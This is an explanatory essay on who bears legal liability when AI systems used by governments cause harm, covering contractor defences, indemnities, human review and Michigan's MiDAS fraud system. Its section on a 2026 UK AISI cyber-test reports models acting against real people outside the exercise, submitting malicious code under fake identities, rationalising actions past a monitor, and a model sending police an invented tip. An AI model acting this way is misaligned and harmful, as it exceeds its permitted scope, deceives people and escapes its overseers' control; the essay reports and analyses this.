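It is unfair to make a vendor pay for an immune agency's share of the fault. A vendor that was 20% to blame for the week in the cell might have to pay the full $100,000. But the dissent would make the victim bear the whole loss, including the part that was the contractor's fault. Its reasoning also rests on war powers, so it offers little to a vendor whose model misidentified a burglar in Ohio.

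Congress has already protected contractors that test atomic weapons, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that it could limit any new protection to contractors following specific government commands. In *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026), the law firm Freshfields expects more suits to reach discovery, because a judge often can't tell what the government ordered without looking at the contract, the instructions and the contractor's conduct. It adds that another April ruling, *Chevron USA v. Plaquemines Parish*, makes it easier for companies to move some suits over wartime federal contracts out of state court. Moving a suit may get a company a friendlier judge, but it doesn't give the company immunity.

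### Three versions of the detention

Suppose a federal agency made the arrest, and the vendor's product includes a filter that withholds a suspect's name when the records give conflicting dates of birth.

The vendor has the strongest claim to the government's protection when the agency orders the filter removed in writing. For example, an official might complain that the filter blocks too many useful answers. The vendor replies that without it, the model merged different people's records in 3% of the vendor's tests, and the official orders it removed anyway. A suit over the missing filter would then challenge the government's choice. It is settled that a contractor isn't liable for doing exactly what the federal government validly ordered. Applying that rule to switching off software is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

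The vendor could still lose. The Yearsley defence fails if the official had no authority to give the order, for instance because a statute required the filter. Whether the Boyle defence is available depends partly on the court. Law360 reports that the Third, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally confined it to military equipment. The vendor must also have warned the agency honestly. Saying that removal "may affect accuracy" probably wouldn't be enough if the vendor knew about the 3%. And the order protects the vendor only from claims about the missing filter. If the model also attached the wrong man's photograph to the summary, and nobody had discussed that problem, he could sue over the photograph.

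If the agency buys the standard commercial model, the Boyle defence probably fails, because no official considered how the model should handle shared surnames. Two Supreme Court opinions strongly support this principle, but neither case involved stock equipment, and applying it to AI is an inference. The vendor could still win without the defence, because the man would have to prove under state law that the model was defective or the vendor careless, and that this helped cause his arrest. A version made for the government, such as Claude Gov, is harder to classify. Its maker would have to show that officials chose the feature that caused the harm, not only that they tested the finished model.

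The vendor is least protected when it fails to do monitoring that the contract required. Under Hencely, federal law doesn't displace a state negligence claim over such a failure. Even before that ruling, a federal appeals court had refused a contractor the Yearsley defence in litigation over the Office of Personnel Management data breach.

But Hencely only removed an obstacle, and state law still determines whether the vendor owed any duty to a man who wasn't a party to the contract. Courts could follow the New York ruling that protected a water company after a warehouse burned down. The man would also have to show that proper monitoring would have caught the confusion in time. That would be difficult if the contract only required someone to review a sample of requests once a month.

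Written records could decide any of these cases. Freshfields advises contractors to negotiate detailed specifications and to record the government's instructions as they receive them. Hencely had the unusual advantage of an official investigation that blamed the contractor. If an agency never investigates a wrongful arrest, the victim has to gather that evidence himself.

### Is a hosted model a product or a service?

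An AI model that runs on the vendor's servers could count as a product or a service, and the answer affects both the claim and the defence. Strict product liability generally applies only to products, so a vendor would prefer to call its model a service and make the claimant prove carelessness. But Boyle was about a product, and courts disagree about whether its defence extends to services. A judge is unlikely to let the vendor call the model a service to avoid strict liability and a product to use the Boyle defence.

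Courts have only begun to classify AI systems. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, the chatbot company. The judge treated its app as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A court might treat a summary of a police file either way. The man would argue that merging two people's records is a design defect, and the vendor would argue that his complaint is about information.

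Hosting also complicates matters because the vendor keeps working after the sale. A court could sensibly treat the trained model as a product and the monitoring and updates as services. The vendor could then try the Boyle defence for the model and the Yearsley defence, which arose from construction work, for the services. Yearsley is harder to satisfy in one respect, because the government must have directed the work. Under Boyle, the vendor can write the specifications itself as long as officials give them real consideration and approve them.

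### Does an any-lawful-use term authorise the harm?

An any-lawful-use term permits the agency to use a model but doesn't direct the vendor to build it in a particular way. Both defences depend on what the government told the vendor to do. In the GEO case, the company had authority to run a detention centre, but the trial judge found nothing in the contract that instructed it to adopt the work rules. Similarly, a term that lets the police use a model for any lawful investigation contains no instruction about how the model should handle surnames it might confuse.

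The vendor has a better argument if the man claims that the vendor should have blocked the detectives' request. If the contract forbids the vendor from blocking lawful requests, a state-law duty to block them would contradict the contract, much as a duty to install an inward-opening hatch contradicted Sikorsky's contract. GSA's March draft banned discretionary refusals, which would have strengthened this argument, but the clause now in force has no such ban.

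Even then, the word "lawful" limits how much the term protects the vendor. Summarising the burglary files was lawful, but arresting someone without probable cause wasn't. The vendor would have to persuade a court that the use was only summarising files, while the man would argue that it was identifying someone to arrest. The term might protect a vendor from the complaint that it failed to refuse, but probably not from the complaint that its model was wrong.

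### What is a precise specification for a trained model?

An agency can specify some parts of an AI system precisely, such as whether a filter is on or what confidence score triggers a match. But nobody can draw a model's billions of weights the way an engineer can draw a hatch. The agency usually specifies the model by its performance, much as it might order an air conditioner by its cooling capacity.

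The same problem arose with older technology in a 1997 Eleventh Circuit case. Past Paper Hero's study guide to the case, *Gray v. Lockheed Aeronautical Systems Co*, reports that Lockheed lost the Boyle defence because the Navy had not approved precise specifications for the servo at fault or for how Lockheed tested it. Approval of the whole aircraft didn't count as approval of every choice inside it, and the same would probably be true of an agency's approval of a whole AI model.

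In *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice*, Skubisz-Gonzalez considers a newer example, the Army's mixed-reality headset. Microsoft won the contract, worth up to $21.88 billion, in 2018. Four years later, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the Army planned to judge the system by whether soldiers accepted it, but had not defined how to measure acceptance. In April 2025, Anduril took over the contract and began fitting its own software to Microsoft's hardware. Skubisz-Gonzalez doubts that anyone could have written precise specifications for either company, and asks who would be responsible for a failure in the connection between the software and the hardware.

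An error rate might count as an approved specification in some cases. Suppose the vendor shows officials that the model wrongly merges 1 in 200 pairs of files with the same surname, and they accept that rate because a stricter model would miss too many real matches. A jury that found 1 in 200 unacceptable would be second-guessing the kind of trade-off that Boyle protects. A contract promising "high accuracy" wouldn't show that officials had accepted a particular trade-off. The approval would apply only to the version that officials saw. If the vendor later replaced the model and the error rate doubled, the new model wouldn't conform to the specification, even if it was better at everything else.

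Courts could reasonably draw the line here. Doing so would reward vendors for measuring their errors and telling the agency about them, which partly offsets the advantage of not measuring them. But people harmed by an error the government knowingly accepted would still have very little recourse.

### The SAFETY Act

Congress has also created protections, such as the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits lawsuits over approved anti-terrorism technology so that fear of liability doesn't keep companies from selling it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grants two levels of protection. Under "Designation", people injured in a terrorist attack can sue only the seller over the technology's failure. They must sue in federal court and can recover no more than the insurance that DHS requires the seller to carry. "Certification" adds a presumption that the seller has a government contractor defence,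 which a plaintiff can defeat only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when applying to DHS.

DHS's *Approved Technologies* and *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* list several AI products that have received approval. The DT&E list covers technology that needs more testing.

| Product | Use | Period of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Omnilert Gun Detect | AI software that analyses customers' camera footage | DHS: March 2025 to March 2030 |
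| Evolv eXpedite | Automated X-ray screening of hand-carried bags | DHS: May 2026 to June 2031 |
| ZeroEyes | AI software that recognises firearms in video | First approval in March 2022, according to DHS; current protection until mid-2029 |
| ROC Watch | AI-enabled technology from Rank One Computing | DHS: July 2026 to June 2029, as a developmental technology |

DHS also approved an earlier version of eXpedite, whose January 2025 entry described its use of machine learning to find guns, knives and bomb parts. The same company's Evolv Express received a new approval in September 2026, but as a "walk-through metal detector". All of these are specialised security products, and no general-purpose AI model appears to have an approval.

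Approval has commercial value well beyond its legal effect. Security Systems News' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act designation* reports that the protection extends to all the company's customers. It quotes a consultant who called the approval a testament to the product's reliability, but he had helped ZeroEyes apply and was once a deputy leader of the DHS programme. In 2024 Kansas legislators passed a budget measure that would have paid for AI gun detection in schools only if the software had this approval and met several other conditions. Fortune (2024) found that only ZeroEyes qualified.

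The Act wouldn't have helped the vendor in the detention case, because it applies only to claims arising from acts of terrorism. ZeroEyes' co-founder acknowledged that limit in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. The Act limits victims' claims if an approved camera system misses a terrorist's rifle, but ordinary law applies if the system mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and the police handcuff a student. A school that buys the system because it "reduces liability" may not realise that the Act doesn't cover false alarms, which are far more common than terrorist attacks.

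### Public Law 85-804

Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets certain agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually dangerous work. It is one of the exceptions to the ban on open-ended government indemnities. The Agent Orange manufacturers had no such promise when they asked the government to reimburse them.

The standard clause is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984). It covers claims by outsiders for death, personal injury or property loss, but only when they arise from a risk the contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear", and only after insurance has paid. With the agency's approval, the main contractor can extend this protection to its subcontractors, which could include the company that trained a model.

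An indemnity preserves the victim's claim, unlike the Yearsley and Boyle defences. The victim sues the vendor, and the government repays the vendor. The clause covers outsiders' claims even when the vendor's senior managers caused the harm through wilful misconduct. The vendor then loses protection only for its own property and for claims by the government. This is good for victims, but it gives the vendor less reason to be careful than an ordinary insurance policy would.

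It is unclear whether the clause would cover a week in jail. "Personal injury" sometimes includes false imprisonment, especially in insurance, but a court might read it more narrowly. The military's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, DFARS, also has a separate indemnity for research work. *Indemnification under research and development contracts* says this indemnity covers only "bodily injury", death and property loss. When a contract combines research with other work, *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* allows both indemnities but limits the one under Public Law 85-804 to work that the research indemnity doesn't cover. Probably neither indemnity, then, would cover a false arrest during a test of an experimental model.

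There appears to be no public record of either indemnity for an AI product, although agencies don't publish a list like the one DHS keeps, and a classified contract could contain one. To get one for the detention case, a vendor would have to persuade the agency to define mistaken identity as an unusually hazardous risk. Officials might hesitate to sign a contract with that definition and then let detectives use the model.

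## What changes when an official approves the output, or nobody does?

A vendor without a government defence or an indemnity can still argue that the officer caused the arrest, because the officer had the files, read the summary and chose to detain the man. How far this argument helps the vendor depends on old rules about causation and warnings, and on whether people who approve a machine's answers catch its mistakes.

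### Does the officer's decision clear the vendor?

The man has to prove two kinds of causation. The vendor's conduct is a factual cause if the officer had no other reason to suspect him. It is a proximate cause if the harm is the kind that made the conduct careless. Arresting the wrong person is an obvious danger of a model that confuses suspects, at least if the vendor knew that police would use it to decide whom to arrest.

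The vendor would reply that the officer's decision was a superseding cause, a later act so independent or extraordinary that a court treats it as replacing the earlier carelessness as the cause of the harm. Ordinary negligence by a second person usually isn't enough. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure, drove into a street excavation and hit a worker. The contractor, which had put up only a flimsy barrier, blamed the driver. New York's highest court still held the contractor liable, because a proper barrier was meant to keep cars out of the site. By the same reasoning, the chance that a busy officer will believe a wrong answer is one of the main reasons to make the answer accurate.

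A second official's approval doesn't necessarily protect the person who sought it either. In *Malley v. Briggs* (1986), a Rhode Island state trooper obtained arrest warrants from a judge, allegedly without good grounds, and argued that the judge's signature protected him. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a judge with a crowded docket will sometimes miss a bad application, so the trooper had to use his own judgment too. That was a civil rights case about a police officer, but a vendor whose customers approve hundreds of results a day is in a similar position.

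Lower courts sometimes hold that an independent decision by a prosecutor or grand jury breaks the chain of causation, though usually not when the police withheld important facts. What the officer knew would probably matter just as much in the detention case. If the summary states flatly that the man is the suspect, the officer's approval does little to protect the vendor. A label reading "possible match, verify identity" protects the vendor more, unless its own records show that officers hardly ever open the files. The vendor's defense is strongest if the officer noticed the two dates of birth and arrested the man anyway, because a warning would have added nothing the officer didn't already know.

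The European Union's highest court has gone further in treating the machine's output as the decision itself. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency argued that it only produced scores and that banks decided whom to lend to. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to. Under the ruling, a company whose score largely determines the outcome cannot avoid data-protection duties just because a human formally makes the final decision. The ruling does not address compensation, and police work falls under a separate law.

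### Is it enough to warn an expert?

A manufacturer normally has to warn the people its product might hurt. For prescription drugs, American courts make an exception called the learned intermediary doctrine, under which an adequate warning to the doctor satisfies the manufacturer's duty to the patient. The doctor can understand a technical warning, knows the patient, and judges the risk for that patient. The manufacturer has no practical way to advise each patient.

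Some of this fits the detention case well, because the vendor cannot warn every person whose name might appear in a police file, and the officer is much better placed to check who this man is. But a doctor can look up how often a drug caused a side effect in clinical trials, while an officer may have only a vendor's claim of "high accuracy" and cannot examine the model. Unlike a patient, who can refuse the drug and can sue a careless doctor for malpractice, the man can't refuse to be a suspect, and the officer may be immune from suit.

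Courts have already dealt with an intermediary who doesn't really exercise judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he took at a mass immunisation clinic in Montana. No doctor there weighed the risk for each person, so the Ninth Circuit held that the maker had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine. An official who approves 200 matches in a shift is more like that clinic than a family doctor. By the same reasoning, the vendor couldn't assume that the official would protect the suspects, even though it still couldn't warn them itself.

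A related rule, the sophisticated user doctrine, excuses a maker from warning trained users about dangers they should already know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied it to a certified air-conditioning technician who said that a maker should have warned him about the toxic gas that heating refrigerant can produce. The same court was stricter about suppliers that leave warnings to a customer, requiring that they actually and reasonably rely on the customer to warn others. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), it upheld a verdict against a company that had supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville because the company had not shown such reliance, even though Johns-Manville knew the dangers of asbestos very well.

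Every officer knows that computers make mistakes, but may not know that this model merges the records of people who share a surname. Perhaps only the vendor has measured that error. A federal agency with its own testing laboratory might count as a sophisticated user of the model, but a ten-person police department shouldn't.

Both doctrines also apply only to warnings. If the vendor could have fixed the confusion at reasonable cost, warning the agency about it generally doesn't make the design acceptable.

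### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The experiment closest to the detention, though fairly old, is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). Participants saw a photograph and the eight most similar faces that software had found in an Australian passport database, and had to pick out the same person or say that nobody matched. They were wrong more than half the time on adult faces. Passport officers who reviewed such results for a living did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

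Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI system's rating. Even the least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when that rating was correct, but they got only 20% right when it was wrong. The most experienced got 45% right when it was wrong.

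Training people about AI may not fix this. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training. All of them could consult a language model's advice while diagnosing six written cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors averaged 73% on the diagnoses, compared with 85% for the others. This is probably the best recent evidence about language models, although doctors working on written cases don't face a patient or a lawsuit.

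Reviewers also miss bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

Studies of public officials are less discouraging. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts and found that they trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert. The study took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made the civil servants unusually wary. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in only some bail cases. The score did not make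 the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate, but following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse.

The most encouraging result comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave child-welfare hotline staff some incorrect risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they had the caller's account and other records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

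That difference matters for the detained man. The officer had two files with different dates of birth, while a radiologist given a misleading rating has only a difficult image to check it against. Failing to compare the files is a worse mistake than misreading a mammogram, so a court could reasonably put more of the blame on the officer than most of the laboratory results would suggest. The case for blaming the officer would be weaker if the vendor's product had shown only the summary.

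### Who takes the blame?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests people can't do well. It also argues that these policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because officials and vendors can both cite the human reviewer as the protection against errors.

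In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him partly on a risk score whose workings the vendor kept secret. The state's supreme court allowed the use of such scores, largely because judges could depart from them and would receive written cautions about their limits. The court did not ask for evidence that judges could tell a bad score from a good one.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead. This would be slow, and a small police department couldn't run its own experiments, but it could ask the vendor for them.

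Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person overseeing an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term inverts the purpose of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. For example, in 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators also faulted Uber's safety practices and found that the car's software made no allowance for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

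The driver was at fault, so this wasn't simple scapegoating. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family, as is typical in civil cases, where claimants pursue the defendant with money. The danger is greater when the operator is a government official. If a court decides that the officer's approval was a superseding cause, the vendor owes nothing. If the officer then has qualified immunity, the victim gets nothing from either of them, even though the officer is legally at fault.

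Agencies should still keep the official. A person facing arrest or the loss of a benefit needs someone who can hear an explanation, consider facts the model never received, and reverse the decision. Someone also has to answer for the decision in court, which a model can't do. Without a reviewer, the errors would remain and nobody would be able to notice them.

Agencies can also design the review to catch more of the AI's errors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an experiment with 199 people and found that making them think before they could rely on an AI's advice reduced how often they followed wrong answers. People liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that chooses by user satisfaction may pick a less effective one. Agencies can also test reviewers, as airport security does. Screening machines sometimes add a picture of a fake weapon to a bag's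 scan to check whether the operator spots it. A police department could similarly add known false matches to the queue and count how many its officers reject.

The rate at which officers reject planted errors would also be useful in court. A vendor that knew officers rejected 95% of them could reasonably rely on human review, but one that knew they rejected only 30% would have a hard time calling that review a safeguard. Police have arrested several people after mistaken face-recognition matches despite nominal human review.

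### When nobody approves anything

If a model acts by itself, the vendor has no approving officer to blame. The best-documented example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it was running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, models went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs and acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

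In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused it, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody at the institute had approved these actions. They took place between July 25 and July 28, when security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within about an hour.

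The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most they could do. It wrote the task, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made breaking the rules appear to be the only way to succeed. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its makers intend. Anthropic had supplied that training. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Anthropic's general-release models come with cyber safeguards, but Anthropic had let the institute run the model without them.

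Each side therefore relied partly on a protection the other controlled. The institute relied on the model's training to keep it within bounds, and there was no filter to stop the model when the training failed.

Each also accepted some of the fault. UK AISI wrote that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its monitoring could not flag or block an action as it happened. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which puts a large part of the duty on the institute itself.

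In its first public statement, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted in August, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. Its October assessment was more direct. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way. Anthropic treated the faulty instructions as a mitigating factor because they had made the task nearly impossible to complete legitimately. The institute pointed out that some runs went wrong even when the model had the instructions it needed.

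Both organisations were investigating themselves, but they shared transcripts, published on the same day and disclosed facts that embarrassed them. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for independent review. The man in the cell is unlikely to get comparable disclosure or an independent review of his case.

Anthropic also said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. This is less reassuring for agencies with special access, because the company supplies Mythos 5 to invited users without the classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), notes that one of Anthropic's monitors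 would probably have missed a similar incident in another test. The model had produced reasons that made its actions look acceptable.

### Could an approval step have stopped it?

Bot Mutiny recounts that Anthropic replayed the run many times without real internet access. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points, but in 13% when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edits made clear that its targets were real developers. This suggests that an agency should require a person's approval before an agent first contacts anyone outside the task. Anyone reviewing the agent's work midway would need the power to halt it, because new information alone rarely stopped the model.

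Asking the model whether its plan is safe isn't a reliable substitute. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the model's summary of its own work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real when they asked it directly, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. Even after they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

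Other models had similar problems. In 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 32%, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never. But Anthropic's newer models also recognised alignment tests more often, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

### Liability without an approving official

Suppose an American agency had run the test, and the maintainer had accepted the code and lost money. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a suit against the United States would have to be based on an employee's earlier decision, not on the model's act. The decision to give the model internet access to make the test realistic looks like a policy choice, which would be immune from suit. The mistake in the instructions looks more like ordinary carelessness, but the maintainer would have to prove that it led to the attack.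 Removing the human from the final step can therefore make it harder to sue the agency, because the remaining decisions are the ones immunity protects best.

The vendor would be more exposed to liability than in the detention case, because no official exercised judgment between the model's output and the harm. A written order to switch off the filters might give the vendor a contractor's defence to a claim about the filters, but not to a claim about the training. The vendor also couldn't easily argue that the agency was a sophisticated user who understood the danger. AISI is about as expert as a government customer gets, and Järviniemi and colleagues still say that they lack the training information needed to explain the behaviour with confidence.

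In July, both the provider and the agency could have argued that they did not foresee this kind of deception. That argument will be much weaker for the next provider and agency, now that the results are public. The maintainer would still have to prove that someone was careless, though some proposed legislation on models' unintended actions would relax that requirement.

An AI action that nobody approved can also reach the police. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed another incident on October 9, in which, during a test, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If detectives had arrested someone because of the tip, Anthropic could have argued that they should have checked it first. But the detectives wouldn't have known a model wrote it, and nobody had warned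 them it might be false.

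## Who paid when automated benefit and record systems failed?

For almost two years, Michigan used a computer system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, fine them and take their tax refunds, mostly without anyone approving the decisions. People who were wrongly accused sued the state, its officials and the companies that built the system. The state eventually paid $20 million, but no reported ruling appears to have ordered any of the companies to pay damages.

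### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports and flagged the differences. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (December 2020), MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and if no reply came within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally committed fraud. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant had also said the mistake was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

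It then sent notices that gave people 30 days to appeal. After that, it demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. If people didn't pay, it had their tax refunds intercepted. Many people missed the deadline because the notices had gone to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked.

Some of the original flags were also wrong. Under a practice called income spreading, MiDAS could take a person's earnings for a three-month period and divide them equally among its weeks. Someone who worked in the first month and claimed benefits in the next two would appear to have been earning the whole time. Khadija Cole, for example, received a notice that she had earned $733.45 every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014. The agency demanded $4,706 from her, plus a penalty of $18,824.

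Judge David Lawson, who heard the federal case, wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that a clerk could have applied on paper. The agency had supplied those rules, so it couldn't claim to have bought a model nobody understood.

Michigan's unemployment agency says computer errors caused about 40,000 people to be wrongly accused of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The best-known error rate comes from a smaller group. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (March 2018) repeats the plaintiffs' allegation that a state review of 22,427 automated findings found no fraud in more than 93% of them. That is about 20,900 wrong findings, so the 40,000 figure must include others. The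 plaintiffs also alleged that the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. If so, the agency had little financial reason to look for mistakes.

### Who built which part?

Three companies worked on the system. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, helped the state write its request for bids and then ran the project office. FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, agreed in August 2011 to adapt one of its existing products into MiDAS. SAS Institute, from North Carolina, signed a contract in December 2012 to provide separate fraud-detection software whose results would go into MiDAS.

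The agency's technology director testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. FAST turned them into code and built the templates for the questionnaires and notices. In its contract, FAST promised that these would meet the delivery requirements of federal and state law. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the wording.

CSG gave the agency both good and bad advice. It recommended income spreading and urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" and to offer fewer answers that would lead to a finding of no fraud. But it also recommended that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, and that an examiner review the system's recommendations. The agency adopted income spreading and ignored the advice on clearer wording. CSG is partly responsible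 for the lack of a reviewer, because the request for bids it helped write required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention".

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The following month, the federal Department of Labor told the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that an automated system may not make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

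The software mostly did what the agency wanted, so the failure was more like an agency telling a model to name a suspect in every case than like a defective model. But here the vendors helped design and build the process that produced the wrong answers.

### The claims against vendors and officials

An earlier federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, did not seek damages. The state settled it by agreeing to suspend collections and review its automated findings. In March 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued for damages in the same court. The agency had demanded $34,475 from Cahoo, including a $28,380 penalty, and she said she had been evicted as a result. The plaintiffs sued three companies, 12 of their employees and seven state officials. They did not sue the state because of its immunity.

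The ordinary injury claims against the vendors failed within a year. Lawson agreed that the makers of a fraud-detection system could expect it to injure people seeking benefits, because those people were its target. That reasoning would help the man in the detention case, who also wasn't a party to the vendor's contract. But Lawson held that Michigan's negligence and product liability law didn't let the plaintiffs recover for purely economic losses, or for emotional distress without a physical injury. The warranty claims failed because the plaintiffs had neither bought nor used the software. Much of the harm that benefit systems cause is economic, so the rule against recovering purely economic losses protects their vendors even when the software is badly made.

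The plaintiffs still had constitutional claims under Section 1983, but these could succeed against a company only if it counted as a state actor.

### When is a vendor a state actor?

The Constitution mostly restrains governments, so a private company can violate someone's constitutional rights only if a court treats its conduct as the government's. Public funding alone isn't enough. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school that depended almost entirely on public funds was not a state actor when it fired its staff. A plaintiff usually has to show that the company performed a function traditionally reserved to the state, that the state compelled its conduct, or that the two acted so closely together that the conduct belonged to both.

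CSG and SAS contested the point from the start, though FAST didn't. Lawson ruled against CSG and SAS in March 2018 because they had been closely involved in the state's work. CSG ran the project office on site, and its contract made it responsible for "mentoring" state employees. SAS had to test its software and repair defects under the direction of state managers. The opinion isn't entirely consistent, because Lawson wrote that the public-function test "plays no role here" but then counted against CSG the fact that running unemployment benefits is traditionally a state power. He also had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. But FAST and CSG both contested the point after the parties had exchanged evidence, and lost.

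Close government direction therefore helps a federal contractor establish the Yearsley defence, but it made SAS look more like part of the state. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson rejected this in 2021, comparing it to the "just following orders" defence that courts have distrusted since the Second World War. A private company can sometimes argue that it relied on a law that a court later struck down, but Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint "representatives" to examine claims, and a computer program isn't a representative.

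A company that is treated as a state actor doesn't necessarily get the same legal protections as an official. CSG claimed qualified immunity but lost because it competed for business and could have negotiated an indemnity or bought insurance. The two agency supervisors who remained in the case later won qualified immunity.

In *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz argued that courts should treat vendors as state actors if their AI systems directly influence government decisions. They were responding to cases in which agencies told courts they couldn't explain or fix the systems they had bought. Nobody is held responsible for the violation if the agency says it doesn't understand the system and the vendor says it isn't the government.

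The Michigan litigation supports the case for treating vendors as state actors better than it supports the claim that agencies don't understand the systems they use. After the negligence claims failed and the supervisors won immunity, the only claims left were those against FAST and CSG as state actors. Without that doctrine, the vendors would have been out of the case in 2018. But the agency understood the rules it had written, and its own lawyer had objected to them. Treating a vendor as a state actor also doesn't guarantee that it will pay. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the vendor helped cause a constitutional violation, and six years after they sued, they had not won damages.

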